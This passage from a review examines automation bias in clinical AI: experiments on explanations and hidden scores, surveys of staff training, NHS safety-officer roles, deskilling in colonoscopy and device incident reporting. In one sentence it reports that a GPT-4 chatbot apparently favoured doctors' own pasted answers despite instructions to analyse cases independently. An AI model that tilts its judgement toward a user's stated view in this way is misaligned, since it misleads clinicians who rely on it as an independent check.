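Hiding the scores stopped the extra unneeded treatments (errors of commission) but not the extra missed ones (errors of omission), which may be more dangerous in respiratory failure. One possible reason is that many clinicians took a hidden score to mean the patient was healthy, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not. Another possible reason, according to Jabbour's group, is that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily.

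The researchers also knew the true diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score. A hospital would not know them in advance, so a real system would have to estimate which of its outputs were wrong, and would leave some of them on the screen.

Hiding scores raised missed treatments by only 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had already used a decision support tool at work, compared with 13 among the 181 who had not. This bears on training because the first group may have learned from experience not to read too much into a missing score. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not statistically test the difference between the two increases.

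### Explanations

An explanation could help a clinician catch an error by exposing bad reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), an earlier study by the same Michigan team, tested that idea with 457 clinicians and used the same three conditions. It ran from April 2022 to January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. About half the clinicians saw only the AI's scores. The rest also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the model.

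Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not restore it, even when they highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour's explanation was that clinicians first have to understand what a heatmap means.

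Results since then are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the review of 57 studies, found that clinicians' reliance on AI did not change with added explanations or changes to the workflow. By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The gain did not depend on their experience. It could have come from accepting more of the AI's correct predictions rather than catching more of its errors.

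Language models can give written explanations, and the form of these explanations can affect diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

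When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the brief answer and 80.0% with the ranked list. These figures do not clearly support the conclusion of Spitzer's group that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The percentages are rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the answer format.

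GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the brief answer). The benefit of reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong, though that left out the cases where the choice of form mattered most.

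Citations are another kind of explanation, one that doctors can check against the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a chatbot that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the chatbot's answers, judged whether each source supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

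The researchers then separated the decisions in which the chatbot could have changed the result for better or worse.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, chatbot right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, chatbot wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

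Checking the sources could help doctors judge the chatbot's answers. On the questions that three doctors had rated, the chatbot was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% when they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors usually abandoned their own correct one. The supportive citations were not assigned at random, so the table doesn't prove that they caused the switches. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source.

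*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites earlier research for the idea that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking an output easier than blindly accepting it, which may help explain these results. A clinician shown a heatmap over the lungs still has to read the X-ray. A citation is quicker to check, but confirming that the source supports the answer does not establish that the answer fits the patient.

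### Judging before seeing the output

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both the AI's explanations and when doctors saw its suggestion. They asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs, with an AI that was right on about 79% of them. The doctors saw the AI's prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images, or a paragraph written by a language model. Half gave their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The other half saw the AI's suggestion from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden.

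By the end, both groups had seen the same information, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a confidence interval from about nine points in the same direction to five in the opposite direction.

The order did seem to affect how doctors reached their answers. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. Among doctors who saw the written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Xu calls this "particularly strong deference" in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. His group recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

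That recommendation is sensible but rests on weak evidence. The 153 doctors were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, about 19 per combination, so the 19-point difference amounts to roughly four doctors. The label is also crude because the task was very hard. Doctors working alone made the right first choice only 11.5% of the time, and each doctor in the study saw only two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. At that rate, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would have about a three in four chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and so could be labelled deferential.

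The same low score weakens another of the study's findings, that wrong advice barely affected the doctors, because they had few right answers to lose. Members of the public had an easier task and were right about 70% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy further. When the AI was right, its prediction raised their accuracy by 8.6 points alone and by 13.4 with a written explanation. When it was wrong, the prediction cut their accuracy by 14.6 points alone and by 21.1 with an explanation.

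Other experiments have had mixed results on whether making a judgment before seeing the advice protects people from wrong advice. Judging first did not help clinicians override the failing AI in the heart-sound study, but it did help trainee teachers in a randomised experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. The teachers' study also raises the possible drawback that people who have committed to an answer may keep it even when the advice against it is right.

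### The cost when the device is right

That drawback may explain a result in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 that scored close to 90% on the test cases on its own. Some doctors consulted it from the start, and others wrote down their own answers first. Total scores did not differ significantly (85% and 82%). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient, doctors who consulted it from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

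Some of this disadvantage may come from the chatbot. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into it along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that it then favoured those answers, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. A device that reads a scan without receiving the clinician's opinion could not be biased by it, so judging first might be less of a disadvantage with such a device.

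Checking sources can also lead doctors to reject correct advice. In Chanda's study, doctors who found no supportive citation kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but failed to adopt the chatbot's correct answer in 33 of 50. Withholding doubtful outputs means losing some correct ones. About 11% of the scores that Jabbour's group withheld were correct, by design, and that share might be larger in a real system that withheld every uncertain score.

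The evidence that explanations have a downside is weaker. In Jabbour's 2023 study, heatmaps slightly increased the benefit of the accurate model. In the Columbia study, doctors gained 17.7 points from the AI with written explanations and 25.8 from its prediction alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

Nobody has measured whether training makes clinicians less accurate when the device is right, and Qazi's nudge result does not isolate this effect. It could matter a lot, because right outputs are much more common in practice than in these trials. Suppose a course or a warning raises clinicians' accuracy by 20 percentage points on wrong outputs and lowers it by 2 points on right ones. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, clinicians would make 9 more correct decisions in every 100. With a device that is wrong on 5% of cases, they would gain one correct decision in every 100 and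 lose about two.

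## Surveys of whether staff are trained

In recent surveys, the share of clinicians with no training in AI ranged from about a quarter to nearly all, depending on the profession and country. Hardly any of the surveys asked whether the training covered automation bias. Much less is known about the training of people who oversee devices inside hospitals, and even less about the training of manufacturers' staff.

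### The National Commission's call for evidence

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The Commission opened a set of online questions to anyone from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and received 761 responses (MHRA, 2026). Individuals sent 511, organisations sent 238, and the rest did not say. Of the individuals, 59% were health professionals, patients or members of the public. Industry and healthcare providers made up 37% of the organisations.

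One of the MHRA's ten findings from the responses is a need for "robust training and improved AI literacy". Health professionals wrote that a lack of AI-specific training could increase the risk of automation bias. Healthcare providers wanted more structured training for their staff, and companies said the people who govern AI systems need training too.

This finding reflects opinion, as the Commission did not ask whether respondents had been trained or what their training had covered. It asked about regulation, monitoring and liability, and respondents brought up training in their written answers. The MHRA does not say how many did. The responses therefore show that some people who chose to take part are worried about training, but not how many staff lack it. The link to automation bias also rests on respondents' judgement.

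Some respondents may have meant a narrower kind of training. In answers about how to monitor devices already on the market, they wanted professionals to take "the training needed to operate AI systems". A course could meet that description without teaching anyone when to doubt the output. The Commission came closest to asking about automation bias in its question on liability, where it asked respondents to consider a professional who follows a wrong answer from an AI tool and one who overrides a correct answer.

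The Commission also held online focus groups in February and March 2026 with 117 people from 31 professional and healthcare organisations. Participants raised automation bias, although it was not among the six themes set in advance. They thought staff were more likely to trust AI too much under time pressure, or when a system seemed authoritative or had official backing. They also thought less experienced staff might not feel safe challenging the AI. If they are right, training individuals would solve only part of the problem, because a junior doctor who spots an error also has to feel able to say so.

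Participants from 18 organisations at a separate meeting on liability said that clinicians often have little information about a device's performance and updates. Even a well-trained clinician would struggle to judge a device's outputs without this information. The Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, surveyed 2,027 NHS staff in 2025, but the survey was about attitudes to AI, not training.

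### Doctors and radiographers

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for doctors. In January and February 2026, the association asked US physicians how much AI training they had received from each of eight sources, including medical school, employers and AI companies. Most had received some, usually from an employer. But only 11% of those with any training, or about 8% of all respondents, had received "a lot" from at least one source. Almost all (92%) were interested in more.

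Two surveys of radiographers, who take X-rays and scans, share the main title *R-AI-diographers*, one covering the UK and the other Europe. Nciki and Hlabangana (2025), in *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists*, surveyed staff at South African training hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, collects results from several other countries.

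| Group | Number | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US physicians | 1,419 | 27% had no AI training from any source | American Medical Association |
| European radiographers | About 2,200 | 50% had no AI education | *R-AI-diographers* (Europe) |
| UK radiographers | 322 | 38% of answers were "none" | *R-AI-diographers* (UK) |
| South African radiologists and trainees | 100 | 95% had never taken part in AI training | Nciki and Hlabangana |
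| Turkish radiology residents | 155 | 84.5% had no formal AI training | *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some surveys counted any training and others only formal training. The UK figure of 38% is also a share of answers rather than of participants, because radiographers could tick more than one kind of training and the 322 participants gave 408 answers. Of those answers, 155 were "none" and 134 were "self-taught". If all the participants answered the question, 48% of them ticked "none".

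Some untrained staff had no AI to use. Half of the European radiographers said that, as far as they knew, they had never used AI, and only 15% used it daily. None of the South African radiologists did. Untrained radiographers who have no AI device pose no immediate risk of automation bias. The share of daily users who lack training would be more useful, but these results do not include it.

The results in the table also do not show what the training covered. The American Medical Association asked physicians where they got their training, not what they learned. In the UK radiographer survey, 33 answers referred to courses run by companies, such as the equipment makers GE, Siemens and Philips. A company may well concentrate on how to operate its own product, and the survey does not show whether these courses also covered the product's errors.

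The training may not have been about medical devices. Among the US physicians, 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, while 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reports that in a survey by Britain's Royal College of Physicians, 79% of physicians said they needed training in AI tools and 66% said they had no access to it. Yet 69% of 305 physicians were using personal AI tools to ask clinical questions.

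One survey asked about automation bias by name. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) reports the views of about 118 people in a specialty that treats lung disease with scopes and other instruments. Before reading a definition, 38% knew the term. After reading it, 81% considered the bias clinically relevant, and 77% thought current training programmes were inadequate for using AI safely. The 38% probably understates awareness of the problem, because people can know that it is possible to trust machines too much without knowing the term. People also tend to agree that a risk matters just after reading about it, so the 81% may be too high.

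Other surveys asked people how prepared they felt. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* cites one in which 57% of UK diagnostic radiographers felt inadequately trained to implement AI. In Switzerland, 68% of medical imaging professionals felt unprepared, and 88% said no specific training was available. Of 270 French radiologists, 73% said they had not received enough information about AI.

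Self-ratings like these are a weak guide to skill. In the South African survey, 78% of participants said they understood the basics of AI and its role in radiology, but almost none had taken part in training, and 77% knew about AI from media reports. Feeling prepared may not protect staff from automation bias. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

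People also choose whether to answer a survey. Those interested in AI may be more likely to respond, and they are more likely to have sought out a course. If so, the true share of untrained staff is higher than the survey figures. Staff who are worried about AI may also be keen to respond, which could bias the figures in the opposite direction.

Even with a perfect sample, these surveys would measure only whether staff attended training, not whether they are competent. All the doctors in Qazi's study would have counted as trained, yet planted errors still lowered their scores.

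### Nurses and general practitioners

There is less evidence on nurses. *AI in the Health Sector*, a 2025 review of the skills that health professionals need, cites a survey in which most nursing staff had learned their AI skills on their own. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), staff of every profession and level of seniority agreed that the workforce was underprepared and saw this as a risk to patients. One participant wanted to know what data an algorithm had been trained on, what it could not do and how to evaluate its outputs critically, but did not want to understand its code.

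British general practitioners have asked for training too. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey about tools such as chatbots, one wrote, "It will be coming, but I hope we are trained in it by then". Comments like this show that some staff want training, but not how many have had it.

### Clinical safety officers in England

In England, the formal role of clinical safety officer comes close to that of a local overseer. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products, each require a named officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. The standards apply to health IT in general, including electronic patient records and AI devices.

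Under DCB0129, a manufacturer has to identify how its product could harm patients, reduce those risks and set out the evidence in a safety case. The manufacturer can reuse this document for every customer (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). Each hospital must then carry out its own DCB0160 assessment of the risks of introducing, using, updating and withdrawing the product there.

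The DCB0160 assessment is an obvious place to deal with automation bias. A safety officer could list "radiologist accepts a wrong output" as a hazard and ask what the hospital will do about it. Whether officers do this depends partly on whether they have been taught to look for automation bias.

An officer's training starts with e-learning, followed by a one-day practitioner course of less than six hours. NHS England's *Digital Clinical Safety training* lists eight e-learning sessions. They introduce the standards, then cover the risk management system, its activities and documents, hazard assessment, deployment and decommissioning, and safety incidents, and end with an assessment. No session title mentions AI or how people rely on software.

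The session on hazards and the practitioner course could discuss automation bias, but nothing in the published outline indicates that they do. The e-learning is also fairly old. Its last major update was in November 2023, according to the NHS learning platform's catalogue entry, e-lfh's *Digital Clinical Safety training* (2016).

Oskrochi and colleagues estimate from their own experience in the field that officers' training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules that officers work through alone. If they are right, officers qualify to assess every kind of digital product after about half the 20 hours that Qazi's doctors spent training just on language models.

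Safety officers also have little time for each tool. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and hospital and other provider trusts reported an average of 107 digital tools in use. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (August 2026) reports from the same survey that the average NHS trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers, or roughly one for every 80 tools. Officers probably have even less time per tool than this ratio suggests, because they typically had other duties, and 11 organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job, such as that of chief nurse.

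Many of the required safety assessments appear not to be done. Among the tools for which organisations supplied data, 17.3% had both assessments on record and 70.1% had neither. These figures cover all digital tools, so the rate for AI devices could be higher or lower. Organisations also differed in what they counted, with some trusts reporting three tools and others more than 1,000.

Oskrochi and colleagues treat compliance as a legal requirement. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty, under which NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Recent changes to the law allow a stricter duty to comply, which NHS England is likely to use when it revises the standards.

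NHS England also accepts that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups with safety officers, manufacturers and healthcare providers between January and July 2025, and every group identified AI governance as a gap. A public consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. New wording on AI would achieve little unless the safety officers' course changed to match.

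### Other overseers and manufacturers' staff

None of these surveys gives a training figure for medical physicists, hospital AI leads, procurement staff or hospital managers. The available evidence on these groups comes mostly from interviews. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, one participant's biggest concern was "skilling-up" the NHS so that it could specify and buy AI and fit it into patient care. Participants also wanted new roles, such as an "AI nurse" to supervise the systems. Someone would still have to decide what the person in such a post needs to know.

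There is some indirect evidence about the training of procurement staff. About three-quarters of the tools in the freedom of information survey had no record of the manufacturer's safety case, which a hospital should obtain before it buys. One organisation said it did not request the document during procurement because suppliers should provide it by default. This suggests a gap in knowledge or procedure, though not one directly related to automation bias. The safety officers' e-learning is partly intended for procurement teams, but e-lfh does not show how many of them have taken it.

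The surveys also leave out manufacturers' staff. Software developers and testers can take the same e-learning, and DCB0129 requires each manufacturer to have its own safety officer, but neither fact shows how many designers and engineers have studied how clinicians respond to wrong outputs.

Manufacturers usually appear in surveys as a source of training for other people. When the American Medical Association asked physicians how they would like to receive AI training, only 14% chose AI companies, the lowest share for any of the nine options, while 39% chose a live "sandbox" in which they could experiment with tools. A sandbox would also suit the practice with wrong advice that Nguyen's group proposes.

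### What staff are supposed to learn

Published frameworks differ in how directly they address automation bias. *AI in the Health Sector* identifies five areas of competence: AI fundamentals, ethics and law, data analysis and management, communication and teamwork, and evaluating AI tools. The last comes closest to addressing automation bias, but a nurse could learn to evaluate a tool's published accuracy without learning to notice when she is deferring to the tool.

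Health Education England's *Developing healthcare workers' confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)* recommends educating healthcare professionals in all roles and at all career stages. The aim is for clinicians to be able to "determine appropriate confidence in AI-derived information" and weigh that information against other evidence, which is close to calibrated reliance.

*NAIL-G*, a 2026 framework, sets out tasks for nurses who use AI tools. Before using a tool, nurses confirm its purpose and check that their organisation has approved it for that use. Afterwards, they compare its recommendations with clinical guidelines, local policies and the patient's data. They also report hazards and near misses.

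The English safety officers' course teaches officers to foresee hazards before a product goes live and to keep the paperwork up to date, while *NAIL-G* is largely about what a nurse does with each recommendation. A hospital needs both kinds of training, because officers cannot check every output and nurses cannot track a device's overall error rate.

Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgement, not just a human's presence. Their framework is conceptual and includes no data on how many clinicians would meet that standard.

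*NAIL-G* suggests ways to measure progress, including the percentage of AI recommendations that staff have independently verified and documented, and the number of AI-related incidents and near misses reported each quarter. Hospitals could collect both, but neither shows whether nurses catch errors. A nurse might read a wrong recommendation, look for something in the notes to support it and record the check as complete, much as doctors in Chanda's study often accepted wrong answers that a citation seemed to support. Testing nurses on outputs already known to be right or wrong would be more direct, and the same test would work for doctors and radiographers.

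## Records from hospitals: use, lost skills and reported incidents

Some hospital records can show what clinicians do with a device over months of ordinary work, which experiments and surveys cannot. Usage logs show how often clinicians use a device and how often they override it. Detection rates tracked over time can show whether clinicians are getting worse at finding disease on their own, and incident reports describe failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. But these records rarely include what the clinician would have decided without the device, so it is hard to tell automation bias from an ordinary mistake.

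### When clinicians stop using a device

The TRICORDER trial tested an AI stethoscope in British general practice. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms each give a yes-or-no result for one condition: a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation or valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive stethoscopes and training in their use, and 109 to continue usual care. Under the protocol, clinicians decided when to use the device.

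Over 12 months, the practices with stethoscopes diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without them (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). StatsChat (2026) points out that this interval is compatible with an increase of at most 2%.

Low use probably explains much of this result. By the end of the 12 months, 70% of the practices with stethoscopes had stopped using them or used them infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). The trial's 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 per user. In total, there were fewer than two examinations for every 100 registered patients.

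In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes Kelshiker's explanation that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with electronic patient records. If he is right, many GPs stopped using it because it was inconvenient, not because they distrusted it, and training would not have solved that problem. False alarms may also have put some of them off. Digital Health reports that two-thirds of the people flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or heart scan.

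Patients examined with the stethoscope were diagnosed with heart failure nearly twice as often as patients who were not. Medcalf presents this as a sign that the device worked well when doctors used it. But GPs presumably chose it more often for patients with symptoms such as breathlessness, who would have been diagnosed more often even if the stethoscope had not helped detect the condition. The randomised comparison avoids this problem, but it included too few examinations to show much about what regular use would achieve.

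### Acceptance and override rates

Software can log whether clinicians follow a device's advice, but few researchers have published such figures. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Six reported how often clinicians used the system, with rates from 45% to 89% of eligible cases.

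An override rate of 12% means that clinicians accepted 88% of alerts. Clinicians should accept most of an accurate device's outputs, so a high acceptance rate is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use a device that is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and both have an override rate of 12%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the 100 wrong outputs | 80 | 10 |
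| Overrides of the 900 right outputs | 40 | 110 |
| All overrides | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 90 |

Staff at hospital B accept nine in ten wrong outputs and reject more of the correct ones than staff at the other hospital, but both hospitals have the same override rate. A higher override rate would not be reassuring either, because staff with alert fatigue may be dismissing correct warnings.

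An acceptance rate is more informative when it is higher than the device's accuracy. If a device is right 80% of the time and clinicians accept 88% of its outputs, they must be accepting at least eight wrong outputs in every 100. But they might have made the same mistakes without the device. To find out, a hospital could ask clinicians to record their own reading of a sample of cases before they see the device's output, then compare both with the confirmed diagnosis.

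Override rates can also reveal a change in the device. Participants' scores in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment imply that they disagreed with the AI on at most 29% of recordings in the first block and on 58% in the last, when all its answers were wrong. But few participants mentioned the failure without prompting. A hospital that plotted its override rate could detect such a failure even if most of its clinicians did not report it.

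An override log does not show when staff fail to use a device. A GP who leaves an AI stethoscope in a drawer never overrides it, so a hospital or practice also needs to know how many eligible patients the device was used on.

### Lost skills

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own ability through regular use of a device. Clinicians are supposed to catch the device's errors, so if using it makes them worse at the task, this safeguard gets weaker the longer they use it. A faulty device also becomes harder to switch off, because staff are less able to work without it.

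The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres used the software on some days and not on others, so the same endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. All 19 were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

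The researchers compared the three months before the centres started using the AI with the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when staff were still getting used to the AI.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

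If deskilling caused this drop, a hospital could misjudge the value of its device. A hospital that compared only the last two rows would conclude that the AI raised detection by about three points, even though its endoscopists had found adenomas more often before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

But the last row shows that detection with the AI on was lower than it had been before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Another possible explanation for the results is therefore that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without the AI even if no one had lost skill.

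The centres became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left them free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists may have hurried as a result, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the scope out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that withdrawal time could have had a large effect on detection. She also thinks the statistical adjustment probably did not remove all the differences between the two patient groups.

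Among the five female endoscopists, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń's group acknowledges that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back towards the average even when nothing has changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss seems to have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

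Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the AI was off. Budzyń's group similarly suggests that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused without them.

The journal later published several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the AI switched off. In a reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

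Sánchez's October 2026 review found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other studies did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori worked on both studies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

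| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before its introduction.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their endoscopists had stopped using AI completely by the third phase, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. However, most hospitals that buy a device intend to keep using it, so the loss could persist there.

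The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill. The inexperienced endoscopists did their third phase about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The experienced endoscopists got no measurable benefit from the AI and may never have relied on it much. The trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and some of the Polish loss may have been in polyps of that size. Its estimate for the experienced group is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes a fall of up to about five percentage points, close to the six in Poland.

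*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes the other study, which followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. Its design was closer to that of the Polish study, because endoscopists worked both with and without AI over the same period. Those who already had high detection rates continued to improve when working without AI, and the rest showed no significant change. Pedersen's group warns that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons, which could mask some deskilling.

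It is still uncertain whether AI makes endoscopists worse. These studies measured how often endoscopists found growths on their own, which is only a rough guide to how well they oversee a device. A more direct test would measure how often they find polyps that the AI misses while it is switched on.

### Reported incidents

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Reports about AI devices are few and unevenly spread. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of 691 devices, found 489 reported adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), all involving just 36 of the devices.

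The other 655 devices had no reported events, but this does not show that they were safe. Some may have had few users, and others may have made errors that clinicians did not notice or report. A large number of reports does not show that a device is dangerous, either. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, of which 231 were labelled "malfunction". Many of these described mistakes by users, such as one person who got a false result from an expired cartridge of test strips, so counting the labels would wrongly attribute those mistakes to the device.

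These were not cases of automation bias, since using an expired strip is different from accepting a doubtful result. But they show that the categories reveal little about the part people played in an incident. The same paper notes that it is often unclear whether the AI had anything to do with a reported event. Some of the detail is in the written descriptions, which the paper describes as too numerous to analyse at scale. Language models could now do much of that reading, but they could not recover details missing from the descriptions.

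Automation bias is especially likely to go unrecorded because the clinician usually doesn't know it has happened. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the software also missed notices nothing unusual at the time. If the cancer is found a year later, the hospital may record a missed diagnosis without checking what the software had shown.

Manufacturers expect even a good device to miss some cancers, so a miss within the advertised error rate may not be a malfunction or seem worth reporting as one. Clinicians may also be reluctant to report that they followed a device when they should have known better, particularly if they remain accountable for the decision.

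A study summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices were recalled, 182 times in total, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

These recalls suggest that clinicians encounter devices with faulty outputs, often while the product is still new to them. They do not show how many clinicians accepted those outputs. A hospital could estimate this by checking how often staff overrode the device in affected cases before the recall, but only if it had kept both the outputs and the clinicians' decisions.

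### Monitoring after a device goes live

There is little evidence that hospitals routinely collect these records and act on them. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue their oversight after launch.

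The review does not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Researchers who write about building and launching a tool may not describe the committee that checks it afterwards, and clinicians may raise problems informally. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general. But if oversight is informal, doctors may each see a few odd results and never learn that their colleagues have seen them too.

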